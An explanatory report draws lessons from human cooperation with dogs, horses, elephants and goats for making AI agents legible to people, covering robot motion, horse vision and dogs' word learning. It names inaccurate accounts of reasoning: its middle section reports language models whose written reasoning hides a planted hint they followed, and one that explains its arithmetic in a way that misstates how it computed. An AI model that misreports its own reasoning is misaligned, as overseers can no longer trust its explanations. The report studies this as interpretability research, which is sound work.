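# What Human Cooperation with Domesticated Animals Implies for AI Partners That People Can Read

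## The question and the concepts it needs

A guide dog and its blind handler divide the work of getting through a city. The handler keeps track of where they are and decides where to turn, while the dog holds a straight line, steers round obstacles and stops for hazards. *Towards Robotic Companions* (Hwang, Jung and colleagues, 2024), a study of 23 handlers and 5 trainers, describes how the handler feels the dog's movements through the rigid handle of the harness. When the dog swerves, the handler cannot see what it is avoiding, and the dog has no way to explain.

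For thousands of years, people have worked with dogs, horses and other animals whose senses and concepts differ from their own. Working with AI agents, meaning programs that carry out tasks in many steps with little supervision, is similar in some ways. An agent takes in text, images or sensor readings in a form that no person does, and it sorts them by categories that nobody chose. This report asks how partners with different senses and concepts coordinate, and which of their methods would help people work with AI agents. Roboticists and animal researchers have asked versions of this question before. Gácsi, Szakadát and Miklósi (2013), in *Assistance dogs provide a useful behavioral model to enrich communicative skills*, looked for a model for assistance robots by watching 32 assistance dogs and their owners do a carrying task.

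Unlike a dog, a language model (a program that learns from large amounts of text to produce more of it) can offer an explanation for anything it does, but that explanation may have little to do with what happened inside the model.

### Domestication, taming and training

In *From Wild Animals to Domestic Pets, an Evolutionary View of Domestication*, Driscoll, MacDonald and O'Brien (2009) make the usual distinction between taming and domestication, which people often confuse. Taming changes one animal's behaviour through its own experience. Domestication changes a population genetically over many generations of breeding under human influence, giving the animals an inherited tolerance of people. A Spanish fighting bull is domesticated but not tame. A hand-raised cheetah is tame, although its species has not been domesticated. Training is narrower than either and means teaching one animal particular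 behaviours, such as stopping on command.

Myanmar's timber elephants show how far taming and training can go without domestication. Nobody breeds these elephants selectively. They mate mostly at night in the forest, in some places with wild bulls, according to *Birth seasonality and calf mortality in a large population of Asian elephants*. At about four, calves go to a camp for a month, where handlers tame them by first restraining them with ropes, then rubbing them all over and singing to them several times a day. Once a calf is used to their voices and hands, the handlers begin training it to follow commands such as raising a foreleg or turning left. Crawley, Nandar and colleagues (2024), in *Asian elephant calf physiology and mahout perspectives during taming in Myanmar*, followed 41 calves and found that cortisol, a stress hormone, was 50–70% higher over the first few days and settled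 within seven to ten days. Each generation has to be tamed again because the elephants have not been bred for tameness.

*Searching where the treasure is* recounts that breeders produced genetically tame foxes within 10 to 15 generations by keeping only the animals that approached strangers offering food. Even so, the genes only make tameness possible, and a fox or dog that grows up without people does not become tame.

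Specialists still disagree about what domestication is. In *Seeking consensus on the domestication concept*, Spengler, Tang and colleagues (2025) collected several dozen published definitions that conflict on points such as whether domestication must benefit people and whether only intentional breeding counts. Intention probably shouldn't be required, since Driscoll and colleagues infer that wildcats became house cats mainly by natural selection around early farming settlements. One recent proposal would count bed bugs and house sparrows as domesticated but not racehorses or broiler chickens. Kohl (2025), in *Domestication is adaptive evolution in response to human use*, rejects that proposal and defends the older, genetic core of the concept.

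The genetic core is the part that matters for a comparison with AI. A way of working with dogs that depends only on training might carry over to any partner that can learn, but one that depends on how generations of selection changed dogs carries over only where something in the making of an AI system has the same effect.

### Signals and cues

A signal is a behaviour that evolution, a trainer or a designer shaped to inform another party. A cue is anything another party can learn from, whether or not anyone meant it to inform. When a guide dog drifts left to get round a bin, the handler learns something from the movement of the handle. That movement is only a cue, because the dog was avoiding the bin. When the dog stops at a kerb because a trainer taught it to, the stop is a signal. Trainers often call their spoken commands "cues", but by these definitions a command is a signal.

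Biologists define signals more strictly. In *The Transition from Animal to Linguistic Communication*, an act is a signal only if it affects other organisms, evolved because of that effect, and works because the receiver's response also evolved. The last two conditions rule out a push, which also makes another animal move. They would also rule out the guide dog's stop, which comes from training rather than evolution, so the wider definition suits working animals and machines better.

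*The Indexical Voice* describes cues as information "given off" and signals as information "given", and points out that a cue can evolve into a signal when an animal gains by exaggerating it. A loud voice may at first reflect a strong body and later become a display of strength. Robotics engineers also use this kind of exaggeration and have worked out how much of it helps.

### Legible and predictable motion

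*Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguished two properties that roboticists had tended to treat as one. Predictability is how closely an agent's behaviour matches what an observer who knows its goal would expect. Legibility is how quickly and correctly an observer can infer what the agent intends, or why it acts, from what the observer can perceive. A longer account, *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014), illustrates the difference with handwriting. People write a diary in their usual scrawl, which is predictable, but write more carefully to make a note legible to someone else.

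The mathematics starts from an assumption about the observer, namely that people expect an agent to act efficiently. Efficiency needs a cost, and the simplest is the length of the path. The most predictable path is then the cheapest one to the known goal. For legibility, the observer has seen the hand travel from its start S to some point Q and asks which goal G would best explain that. Bayes' rule, plus the assumption that costlier paths are exponentially less likely, gives approximately

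P(G | path so far) ∝ P(G) × exp(−[cost so far + cheapest cost from Q to G]) / exp(−[cheapest cost from S to G])

The fraction compares going to G by way of the observed path with going there directly. A path's legibility is the average of this probability for the true goal over the movement, with earlier moments weighted more, typically by the time remaining.

Suppose a robot hand is reaching for one of two cups. Both are 40 cm in front of it, one 10 cm to the left of centre and the other 10 cm to the right, and the right cup is its target. The robot incurs a penalty of one unit for each 5 cm of travel, and an observer initially considers both cups equally likely targets. The path with the lowest penalty is the straight line, which is 41.2 cm long. Another path runs diagonally, 10 cm forward and 10 cm to the right, until the hand is in line with the right cup, then goes straight ahead, for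 a total of 44.1 cm.

The distance already travelled is the same whichever cup the observer has in mind, so it cancels, and so does the starting distance, because the cups are equally far away. All that counts is how much nearer the hand is to one cup than to the other. On the straight path, when the hand is 10 cm forward, it is 30.9 cm from the right cup and 32.5 cm from the left. That difference is worth 0.32 units, and the probability of the right cup is 1/(1 + e^−0.32), or 0.58. On the bent path the distances at the same stage are 30 cm and 36.1 cm, and the probability is 0.77. Checking at three moments, with weights of 3, 2 and 1, gives this:

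| Hand's progress forward | Weight | P(right cup), straight path | P(right cup), bent path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cm | 3 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| 20 cm | 2 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| 30 cm | 1 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Weighted average | | 0.67 | 0.82 |

The bent path is about 3 cm longer, but it lets the observer know much sooner which cup to leave alone. Most of the gain comes early, when a person reaching for the other cup could use it. The bent path is also less predictable, and somebody who already knew the goal would consider it only a little over half as likely as the straight one.

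The formula can also give a high score to a path that would confuse people. In the same example with the cups, a hand that first swung 40 cm to the right would score 0.96 at the first check, even though its whole path would be twice as long as necessary. A real person would by then suspect a fault or conclude that the robot was reaching for neither cup. Dragan and Srinivasa had this problem with their own, smoother measure of cost, and dealt with it by capping the cost of a legible path. They call the permitted range a "trust region", and found that exaggeration beyond it made people less sure what the robot was doing.

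They also tested the basic claim on 432 people recruited online, who watched videos of a moving dot, a two-armed robot called HERB, or a human arm. Viewers had to stop the video as soon as they knew the goal. On a score combining speed and correctness, the bent paths averaged 6.75 and the direct ones 5.73, compared with about 2.5 for random guessing. The effect was real but small, accounting for around 2% of the variation. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026) reviews later experiments, which found that legible motion made joint work with a robot more fluent.

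HERB produced the most interesting result, I think it is fair to say, of the whole study.

The direct reach was supposed to be the predictable one, and viewers agreed that it was for the dot and the human arm, but not for HERB. Dragan and Srinivasa then asked five more people how they expected the robot to reach, and got five different answers. One thought its hand was so big that it would knock over the other object, one expected it to move a single joint at a time, and one imagined it pushing against the other object for support. The calculation depends on what the observer counts as efficient, and people have no shared idea of what is efficient for an unfamiliar body. Legibility therefore depends on the observer as well as the agent, so a stranger may not be able to read a dog that its handler reads easily.

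### What a model computes and what it writes

With an AI model, the observer usually sees text instead of a moving arm and has to infer why the model gave its answer. The cause lies in the model's internal representations. An internal representation is the pattern of activity by which a brain or an AI model encodes something it distinguishes. In a brain this activity is the firing of neurons, and in a language model it is long lists of numbers that the model recalculates at each layer of its network.

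These patterns can be quite unlike anything a person would report. Asked for the month six months after August, a person might count on their fingers or picture the year as a circle. The interpretability company Goodfire, in *a geometric calculator*, traced how the language model Llama 3.1 8B does it. The model converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts the result back to February, with each number encoded as positions on circles. The output, "February", is correct but doesn't show these steps. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three mid-sized models encode numbers along a helix, and that the helix is causally involved in addition.

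Reasoning text, also called chain of thought, is the intermediate steps a model writes before its answer. It lets a reader check how the model reached the answer only if the model actually used those steps. Asked for the perimeter of a right triangle with short sides of 5 and 12 cm, a model might write that the long side is 13 cm and add the three sides to get 30 cm. But models sometimes write that the long side is 16, use 13 in the next line without comment, and still arrive at 30, so something other than the written steps supplied the 13. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) discusses this error pattern.

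*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) diagrams the difference between faithful and unfaithful reasoning. In faithful reasoning, information flows from the prompt to the reasoning text and from there to the answer. In unfaithful reasoning, there is also a shortcut directly from the prompt to the answer, so the reasoning text can look sensible even when the shortcut determines the answer. Learning to produce good answers does not by itself remove the shortcut.

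Researchers look for the shortcut by slipping a hint into the prompt, such as "the answer is C", and checking whether a model that follows the hint acknowledges using it. Barez and colleagues cite acknowledgement rates of about 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1, two models from early 2025, but also note a warning that such tests can overstate the problem. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) examined 10,506 cases in which 12 newer open-weight models followed a misleading hint. In 55.4% of them, the reasoning text contained words related to the hint but the visible answer did not. In 11.8%, neither did. Keyword counts are an imprecise measure, since a model can mention a hint without acknowledging that it determined the answer. Results also depend considerably on the scoring method. *Lie to Me* (2026) reported overall faithfulness rates of 69.7% and 82.6% using two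 different methods.

A model's written account of how it reached an answer can differ from the computation that produced it. Barez and colleagues describe how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Inside the model, features that act like a lookup table (something near 36 plus something near 60) operate alongside features that calculate. When asked how it got the answer, the model described adding the digits and carrying the one, as children learn to do at school. This is an explanation after the fact, not reasoning text, but the lesson for reasoning text is much the same. The account is predictable, because a reader would expect it from someone who can add, but it is not legible, because it gives the reader the wrong cause.

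### When a lesson transfers

It is easy to find resemblances between animals and AI systems, and a resemblance alone is weak evidence. A lesson from working animals needs three things before it is worth acting on:

- a well-supported finding about the animals;
- the same mechanism in AI systems, so that whatever makes the method work with a dog or a horse is also there in the machine;
- evidence from AI systems themselves that the method works on them.

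One possible lesson from the harness handle is that people should follow a partner's continuous movements as well as its deliberate signals. For a language model, that would mean reading the reasoning text as well as the answer. Interviews and observation are good evidence that handlers rely on the handle, but weaker evidence of how much safer it makes them. The comparison is weaker on the mechanism. The leg movements that carry the dog round the bin also move the handle, so the dog can hardly swerve without the handler feeling it. Reasoning text is not so rigidly connected to an answer, and the hint experiments show that the two can diverge. Yet those experiments also provide some of the evidence from AI systems needed to support the lesson. In more than half of Young's cases, a person who read only the answer would have missed a mention of the hint in the reasoning text.

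## Signals between partners that perceive and categorise differently

Until 2022, British racecourses marked their jumps in orange, which stands out sharply against grass to most people but hardly at all to horses. The markers were signals meant to help horses judge the jump, but the people who chose the colour could check it only with their own eyes.

A partner with different senses can miss a signal, or perceive it and connect it with something the person did not mean. The second error is harder to notice because the partner's behaviour may look right until an unusual case comes up.

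### What horses and dogs perceive

People see colour with three types of cone, the light-sensitive cells that work in daylight, and horses with two. Paul and Stevens (2020), in *Horse vision and obstacle visibility in horseracing*, give the peak sensitivities of the horse's cones as 428 and 539 nanometres, in the blue and green parts of the spectrum. A horse therefore sees colours from blue to yellow, and can often tell red, orange and green apart only by their brightness. Dogs, like most land mammals other than primates, also have two types of cone.

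A horse's eyes sit at the sides of its head. Each eye has an average field of about 195°, according to Rørvang, Nielsen and McLean (2020) in *Sensory Abilities of Horses and Their Importance for Equitation Science*, so together the eyes cover nearly everything around the animal except a small area behind it. Roth and McGreevy (2025), in *Horse vision through two lenses*, add another blind area immediately in front of the forehead. The region that both eyes see, which helps with judging depth, is 55–65° wide in one review and 65–80° in the other, compared with 120° in people. Vision is sharpest in a narrow horizontal band, so a horse raises, lowers or tilts its head to look at something closely.

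A rider can interfere with a horse's vision without realising it. Some dressage riders arch the horse's neck until its nose points back towards its chest. When the nose is vertical, the eyeball can rotate to compensate, and a test of 16 riding-school horses found no loss of vision. In the most extreme positions, the eyeball cannot rotate far enough. The rider means the rein pressure as a signal about posture, but it may then leave the horse unable to see properly where it is going.

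The two reviews disagree about how sharply horses see. Rørvang and colleagues say horses see less sharply than most other land mammals, while Roth and McGreevy call "poor visual acuity" a myth. In the experiment that Roth and McGreevy rely on, the average horse had to be 20 metres away to see a detail that a person could see at 30, and the best horse could see it at 25. That horse could distinguish about 23 pairs of stripes within one degree of its view, compared with 10 for camels and at most 5 for cattle. These figures support Roth and McGreevy, although the experiment tested only three horses.

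Horses see better than people in dim light. Roth and McGreevy recount an experiment in which four horses told shapes such as triangles and circles apart when it was too dark for the staff to see the horses. Dogs can detect flicker at up to about 75 flashes a second, whereas people stop noticing it at 55–60, so a lamp that looks steady to a person may look like it is flickering to a dog.

Horses hear sounds from about 50 Hz to 33 kHz, and people from 20 Hz to 20 kHz, so each can hear sounds that the other can't. Rørvang and colleagues suggest that some "problem behaviours" are reactions to sounds too high for the rider to hear. *Review of the Foundational Knowledge Required for Assessing Horse Welfare* also reports that horses are poor at locating sounds, distinguishing only directions more than 20° apart. Dogs also hear well above the human range, which is why dog whistles work.

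Researchers know less about horses' sense of smell. *Detecting Welfare in a Non-Verbal Species* cites experiments suggesting that horses can tell a male from a female by the smell of its urine, and a stressed horse by the smell of its blood. A handler who checks a stable by eye can't tell whether it smells alarming to a horse.

People can easily mistake these gaps for a bad attitude. Roth and McGreevy give the example of a horse that is blind in one eye, misses a trainer's visual signal on that side, and gets a reputation for being wilful.

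### Repainting the jumps

Paul and Stevens first worked out how the orange markers look to a horse. They photographed 131 fences and hurdles at 11 British racecourses from about 32 metres away, roughly four strides before take-off. Each photograph included panels of known reflectance, so they could convert the image into the responses of a horse's two types of cone. They also photographed boards painted or covered in alternative colours, from red to blue, in sun, cloud and shade.

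They then calculated how different each marker would look from its surroundings. For an eye with two types of cone, the standard model gives the difference in colour between surfaces 1 and 2 as

|ln(S₁/S₂) − ln(L₁/L₂)| / noise

where S and L are the responses of the short- and long-wavelength cones. If one surface raises both responses in the same proportion, the two terms cancel, because the surface is only brighter and not a different colour. Dividing by the noise in the cones expresses the result in "just noticeable differences". Paul and Stevens treated values below 1 as low contrast, 1 to 3 as poor, and anything above 3 as increasingly good.

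Suppose, using invented numbers, that the noise is 0.15 and an orange board produces a short-wavelength response 8% lower than the turf does and a long-wavelength response 4% higher. The difference is 0.8, so a horse would have trouble seeing the board by its colour. A white board that tripled the short-wavelength response and raised the long-wavelength response by half would give a difference of 4.6. People don't have trouble with the orange board because their third type of cone gives them another comparison, on which orange and green differ a lot.

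The measurements showed that orange markers had low contrast with both the turf and the body of the fence. White, blue and fluorescent yellow generally had much higher contrast. Yellow stood out most against the fence, but in evening shade it contrasted no better than orange with the turf, whereas white and blue still contrasted more than orange. Paul and Stevens therefore recommended white or light blue for the take-off board at the foot of a fence, and fluorescent yellow for the rail across the middle and for hurdles.

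Seeing a marker better need not change how a horse jumps, so they also ran a trial with 14 racehorses and two professional jockeys. The horses jumped pairs of fences, one with orange markers and the other with white, yellow or blue, and Paul and Stevens measured each jump from video. Compared with orange:

- over white, horses took off about 30 cm further from the fence, measured from the leading hind leg;
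- over blue, they took off at an angle about 2° steeper;
- over yellow, they landed closer to the fence, by about 20 cm for the leading front leg and 34 cm for the leading hind leg.

The horses clearly responded to the colours, but they may not have jumped better. Paul and Stevens note that landing closer to the obstacle often goes with good jumping, but that in some equestrian sports, horses that take off further away are less likely to clear it. The effects weakened as horses repeated the jumps. The jockeys could also see the colours, so they may have caused some of the change.

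British racing chose white, although it had the least encouraging result in the jumping trial. In *Racing looks through the eyes of the horse* (2022), the British Horseracing Authority explained that yellow had faded rapidly in tests and announced that all 40 British jump courses would change to white between March and December 2022. It also credited white with "improved jumping performance", a stronger claim than the trial supported.

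In early figures from Stratford, one of the first courses to change, 5.7% of 174 runners fell or unseated their riders, up from 4.2% in 2021, according to Racing Post's *Stratford stresses white obstacles not to blame for recent falls*. That is about ten horses, compared with seven at the earlier rate, and a difference of three could easily be chance.

National figures have improved, and white markers may have helped, but the figures don't isolate the effect of the colour. Racing TV's *British Horseracing Authority confident in benefits of padded hurdles* (2025) includes a statement from the authority putting the rate of falls over hurdles at 1.65%, down from 1.96% in 2016. Over the same years, courses were replacing birch hurdles with padded ones, which the authority credits with reducing the risk of a fall by 11%. The rate of falls in British racing had also been declining for two decades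 before courses repainted any fences.

Irish courses kept orange markings for longer. When the champion Energumene blundered at the first fence of a race at Cheltenham, his trainer, Willie Mullins, suggested that the horse wasn't used to white markings, The Irish Field reported. One mistake proves little, but the suggestion is reasonable. A signal's usefulness depends on both how well the receiver can see it and what the receiver has learned to do in response. Ireland has since planned to adopt white as well.

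### What a word picks out for a dog

A horse that has got used to an object can still shy at it when approaching from the other direction. Many riders explain this by saying that "the other eye has not seen it". Roth and McGreevy reject the explanation, citing an experiment in which two horses learned to tell pictures apart with one eye covered and did as well when the researcher covered the other eye instead. Rørvang and colleagues consider the evidence scant and conflicting. In another experiment, 20 horses that had grown used to a children's playset reacted strongly again when researchers turned it by 90 degrees. One plausible reason is that the turn changed its outline and background, so the horses may have seen a new object even though people saw the same playset.

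Words raise the same problem. When an owner asks for the "red ball", the dog may well bring the right one, but it can't be going by the colour as the owner sees it. It may know the ball by its smell, its texture or the game played with it. The owner won't find out while there is only one such ball in the house. A partner can also group things by use, more broadly than a person would, as when a guide dog offers its handler a low table as a seat.

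Most dogs do not learn the names of objects. According to *Investigating responses to object-labels in the domestic dog (Canis familiaris)*, randomly chosen dogs fail to learn them even after months of intensive training. One group failed to learn object names over four months but did learn commands for actions. So an ordinary dog that runs for its ball on hearing "get your ball" may have learned a routine rather than the word for the ball.

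A small number of dogs, which researchers call gifted word learners, learn the names of many toys just by playing with their owners. Dror, Miklósi and Fugazza (2024), in *Dogs with a vocabulary of object labels retain them*, tested five such dogs on 12 toy names two years after they had learned them, and the dogs still knew between three and nine of them. Dror, Miklósi and colleagues (2026), in *Dogs with a large vocabulary of object labels learn new labels*, found that a small group of gifted dogs could learn a toy's name by overhearing people talk to each other, as 18-month-old children can. Dror stressed in a release from Vetmeduni, the veterinary university in Vienna, that most dogs do not learn this way.

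Neuroscience News' *Dogs Can Classify Objects by Function, Not Just Appearance* describes a 2025 experiment in which Claudia Fugazza and her colleagues tested what a name means to these dogs. Owners played tug with some toys, calling them "pull", and threw others, calling them "fetch". The toys in each group did not look alike. Once the dogs knew the words, the owners brought out new toys and played one game or the other with each for a week, without using either word. Then they asked for a "pull" or a "fetch". The dogs chose the correct new toys significantly more often than chance, according to a summary from ELTE, the Budapest university where Fugazza works.

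The dogs had never heard a name for the new toys and could not go by appearance, so they must have relied on how the owner had used each toy. Fugazza compares this to a person calling a rock and a hammer by the same name because both can drive a nail. But "pull" and "fetch" are also names of games, and dogs are good at learning words for actions, so the dogs may instead have understood the word as "let's play tug" and brought a toy that went with it. The sample was also small and unusual, with seven gifted dogs, six of them border collies, according to Plant Based News' *Some Dogs Can Sort Toys By Function*.

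On either reading, a dog can attach a word to something other than what a person would assume. Suppose an owner teaches the word "rope" using three ropes, and always plays tug with them. The dog might learn that "rope" means a long, frayed thing, or anything used for tugging. Both meanings lead to the same behaviour until the owner buys a rubber ring for tugging, or a rope for throwing. Adding more ropes won't show which meaning the dog has learned if the owner plays tug with those too.

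### Concepts that people have no word for

AI systems can also form categories that nobody taught them. In 2016, the program AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol surprised the best human players, and AlphaGo went on to win. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) suggests that the program may have recognised a general pattern on the board that people had not thought of, though nobody has yet identified any such pattern.

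Chess offers a better-documented case. AlphaZero learned the game by playing against itself, without studying human games. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim describe how Schut and colleagues (2023) searched it for concepts that were new to human players but general enough to teach, then taught them to four grandmasters, each of whom had won a world championship title of some kind. The players got better at solving positions that illustrated the concepts. Four players are enough to show that people can learn some of what a machine has worked out for itself, but these four were among the people most likely to succeed because they already knew so much about chess.

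AlphaZero and the grandmasters didn't need a word for the new ideas, but two players would need one to discuss them. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim argue that people should invent new words for communicating with machines, some for human concepts that machines need to learn and others for machine concepts that people need to learn. A good word replaces a long description and can be combined with other words. Someone who has the word "house" can also say "houseboat", which would be hard to express with only a definition of a house.

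They also want new words to guard against a bias. In 2017 OpenAI found a single unit in a language model whose activity tracked whether a text was positive or negative, which became known as the "sentiment neuron". The name encourages people to assume that the unit responds to sentiment as they understand it, even though it might do so only for the kinds of text they tested. A new label would remind them to check. Similarly, an owner who hears "rope" and pictures a rope assumes that the dog understands the word in the same way.

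One objection to introducing new words is that ordinary language can describe any concept, given enough words. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim largely accept this, but reply that long descriptions are too clumsy to use all the time. The argument for new words is therefore partly about convenience, and it would be weak if ordinary descriptions worked nearly as well. A later set of experiments partly tests whether they do.

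### Teaching a language model a new word

A language model first converts each word, or part of a word, into a list of numbers called an embedding. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) added a new word to the vocabulary of Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small open model from Google, and trained only that word's embedding.

To teach a model a new word meaning "in one sentence", the researchers added "Give me a … answer" to 700 questions, with the new word in the gap. They paired these with one-sentence answers from a stronger model. The new word's embedding, the numbers that represent it in the model, started as a copy of the embedding of an unrelated word, "accurate". Training then adjusted those numbers to make the one-sentence answers more likely, and the model's usual long answers less likely by comparison. They did the same for six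 other concepts and tested the results on 100 new questions.

Each word's score is the share of the gap it closed between the model's normal behaviour and the training examples. Gemma's normal answers averaged 42.9 sentences and the training examples 1.2. The new word cut answers to about two sentences, closing 98% of the gap. A score above 100% means the model went further than its examples.

They also asked Gemma what each new word meant. In a test they call plug-in evaluation, they then replaced the new word in the prompt with the model's own description of it, or with a synonym it had suggested, and measured whether this produced the behaviour.

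| Concept | New word | Model's description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| One-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusals | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The new words worked well for everything except long answers. The descriptions also did surprisingly well, given that nobody had trained the model to describe these words. But the descriptions failed badly on frequent use of "like", where the new word changed Gemma's behaviour completely and its description produced only about a third of the effect.

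Like Paul and Stevens's trial with the racehorses, plug-in evaluation changes the marker and measures what the receiver does. It needs only the model's behaviour, unlike tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. But it tests whether a description works on the model, not whether a person would understand it correctly. The description for wrong answers scored 127%. Yet one of Gemma's descriptions of this word was "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers", along with truncated sentences and random characters. Someone who read that would expect gibberish and might not be on guard against a fluent but false answer.

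When Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma for synonyms of the word for one-sentence answers, its list included "lack". They then asked it for "a lack answer", and the average length of its answers fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request to a different model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, cut the median from 37 sentences to 4. Asked for a "lack" recipe for tiramisu, Gemma replied with little more than "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." Hewitt and colleagues call such a word a machine-only synonym, because it has a meaning for the models that people don't recognise. A person might guess that a "lack answer" leaves things out, but few would think to ask for a short answer that way.

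### Whether language models already share human concepts

AlphaZero learned without human games, so it is not surprising that it developed its own ideas. But language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so one could reasonably object that they must have picked up human concepts along with the words, and that people can simply talk to them.

The neologism experiments support this objection more than the paper's title suggests. All seven concepts in the table already have ordinary English names, and Hewitt and colleagues produced the training examples by prompting a stronger model in English. The model's own English descriptions worked nearly as well on average as the new words. When the researchers put ten examples in the prompt instead of training a new word, Gemma did much worse, but the more capable Gemini-2.5-Pro did quite well. Better models may need invented words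 less, at least for concepts that people can already name.

Another of their concepts, answers to which a stronger Gemini model would assign a higher probability, was harder to name. Examples in the prompt did not reliably get Gemma to produce such answers, but a new word could when they trained it alongside words for short answers and answers containing numbers. This is probably their best evidence for inventing words, but the researchers defined the quantity themselves, so it doesn't show that they had discovered an alien idea inside a model.

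Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim answer the objection more generally by pointing out that a meaningless change to one word in a prompt can drastically alter a model's response, which suggests that the model is sensitive to things people would ignore. They also expect the gap to widen as machines outperform people, because by definition people do not yet know how to do what such machines can do. Sensitivity to wording is good evidence that models process text differently from people, but weaker evidence that their concepts differ. For example, Llama does arithmetic on months using a circular method unlike anything a person would do, but it still uses "February" to refer to the same month as people do.

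"Lack" is a more informative example. Gemma and Gemini were presumably trained on a vast number of ordinary sentences containing the word, and they would use it correctly in most of them. But hardly anyone writes "give me a lack answer", so their training included little evidence of what that should mean. Shared text makes it likely that a person and a model agree on common uses of a word, but it gives much less assurance about uncommon ones. A dog's idea of a rope might also differ from its owner's in uncommon cases.

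Most everyday requests probably don't need a new word. It makes more sense to test the existing word on cases where its likely meanings diverge. Someone who wants an agent to write "high-quality code" could show it two programs, one short and clever, the other longer but easier to maintain, and ask which is better. If the agent picks the short one and the person wanted the other, they can ask for code that is easy to maintain.

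## How animals follow human gestures and ask for help

A dog that runs to the bowl its owner is pointing at may have understood that the owner is telling it where to go, or it may just have gone to whatever was nearest the hand. We can tell which only when the owner points at something far away.

### The object-choice task

In an object-choice task, a person indicates one of several containers and the animal chooses where to look for food. With two containers, an animal that guesses will be right half the time. According to *Self domestication and the evolution of language*, studies from the late 1990s on found that dogs were particularly good at this task and seemed to do better than chimpanzees, although researchers still disagree about what apes can do.

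An animal could ignore the person and find the food by smell. Emily Bray and her colleagues at the University of Arizona prevented this by taping a treat inside each cup, according to the university's release *Puppies are wired to communicate with people, study shows* (2021). Other researchers leave both containers empty until the animal has chosen. An animal might also learn during the test that food turns up near a hand, so researchers check whether it does better in later trials, or give it only one trial. Neither method rules out that the animal learned this before the test, from people who held out feed.

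The person giving the signal may also reveal the answer by accident, as questioners did with Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic. Researchers can check for this with trials in which the person knows where the food is but keeps still. If the animal finds the food anyway, something other than the gesture is guiding it.

### Which gestures horses and goats follow

In *The Responses of Young Domestic Horses to Human-Given Cues*, Proops, Rayner and colleagues (2013) had horses under three years old choose between two buckets. The researchers added food only after a correct choice, and each horse had one try at each signal.

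| Signal | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Pointing, with the arm held out until the horse chose | 18 of 25 |
| Elbow held out to one side | 16 of 25 |
| Looking back and forth between the horse and the bucket | 13 of 25 |
| Tapping the bucket three times, then standing up | 12 of 25 |
| Turning to face the bucket and looking down at it | 11 of 25 |
| Leaving a striped block against the bucket | 12 of 15 |
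| Touching the bucket (three versions, same score for each) | 12 of 15 |

By the usual statistical standard, the horses followed the outstretched arm, the block and the touches, but none of the other signals. The arm and the elbow differed by only two horses, with 18 of the 25 following the arm and 16 following the elbow. If all 25 had guessed, a split at least as uneven as 18 to 7 would occur about 4% of the time, and one at least as uneven as 16 to 9 about 23% of the time. The failures with gaze and body direction are clearer, and adult horses fail with them too, so a person who turns to look at a gate probably tells a horse nothing about it.

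Proops and colleagues think that the horses were mostly drawn to a bucket with something conspicuous beside it, an effect called stimulus enhancement. Of the 12 horses that chose correctly with the block, 10 inspected the block first. The tapping result doesn't fit this explanation very well, because three large taps should draw attention to a bucket at least as well as one brief touch.

Horses follow human cues reasonably well when a person combines several signals. In Liehrmann, Cosnard and colleagues (2023), *What drives horse success at following human-given cues?*, a person stepped towards one bucket, stared at it and pointed at it from about 30 cm above. The 57 horses chose correctly in 7 of 10 trials on average, although individual scores ranged from 2 to 10. They were right 72% of the time when their main caregiver gave the cues and 65% when a stranger did, a difference that chance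 could explain.

Working out whose pointing to follow is more impressive than simply following a pointing hand. In *Horses with sustained attention follow the pointing of a human*, Ringhofer, Trösch and colleagues (2021) had an assistant hide a carrot behind a screen while one woman watched and another faced away. The women then pointed at different buckets, both of which contained carrot to mask the smell. Each horse had a single trial. Of 38 horses, 25 followed the woman who had watched, which is not quite enough to rule out guessing. But 83% of the more attentive half followed her, compared with 44% of the rest.

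This is the best evidence here that horses treat pointing as information from someone. The evidence is still only 15 horses out of 18, and a horse could have passed by preferring the woman who had been facing the buckets, without any idea of what she knew. Young horses showed a similar preference in another of Proops and colleagues' tests. When seeking food, 17 of 20 approached a person facing them rather than one with her back turned.

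Goats seem to rely more on where the person and the hand are. Nawroth, Martin and McElligott (2020), in *Goats Follow Human Pointing Gestures in an Object Choice Task*, first gave 20 sanctuary goats up to 16 trials with ordinary pointing and kept the nine that chose correctly six times in a row. A goat that guessed would have had about a 9% chance of doing this, so most of the nine probably did not pass by luck. But because they were selected for their success, their results may overstate what goats in general can do.

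The nine goats chose the full bucket more often than chance when the experimenter sat between the buckets and pointed, even when her arm crossed her body, a gesture they were less likely to have seen before. When she sat behind the empty bucket and pointed across at the full one, with her finger 90 cm away from it, they chose the empty bucket more often than chance. When she sat still with her hands behind her back, they performed at chance, which suggests she was not giving the answer away. Nawroth and colleagues note that the goats may have understood the gesture but been more strongly attracted to the person. A better test would have the experimenter sit in the middle, with both buckets further away.

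### Dogs and wolves

Dogs can follow more difficult gestures than these. In their review of earlier work, Proops and colleagues report that dogs can use a person's gaze, and also a brief point from a distance that ends before the dog chooses. No hand is then near the container to attract the dog, so the dog must at least remember which way the hand went.

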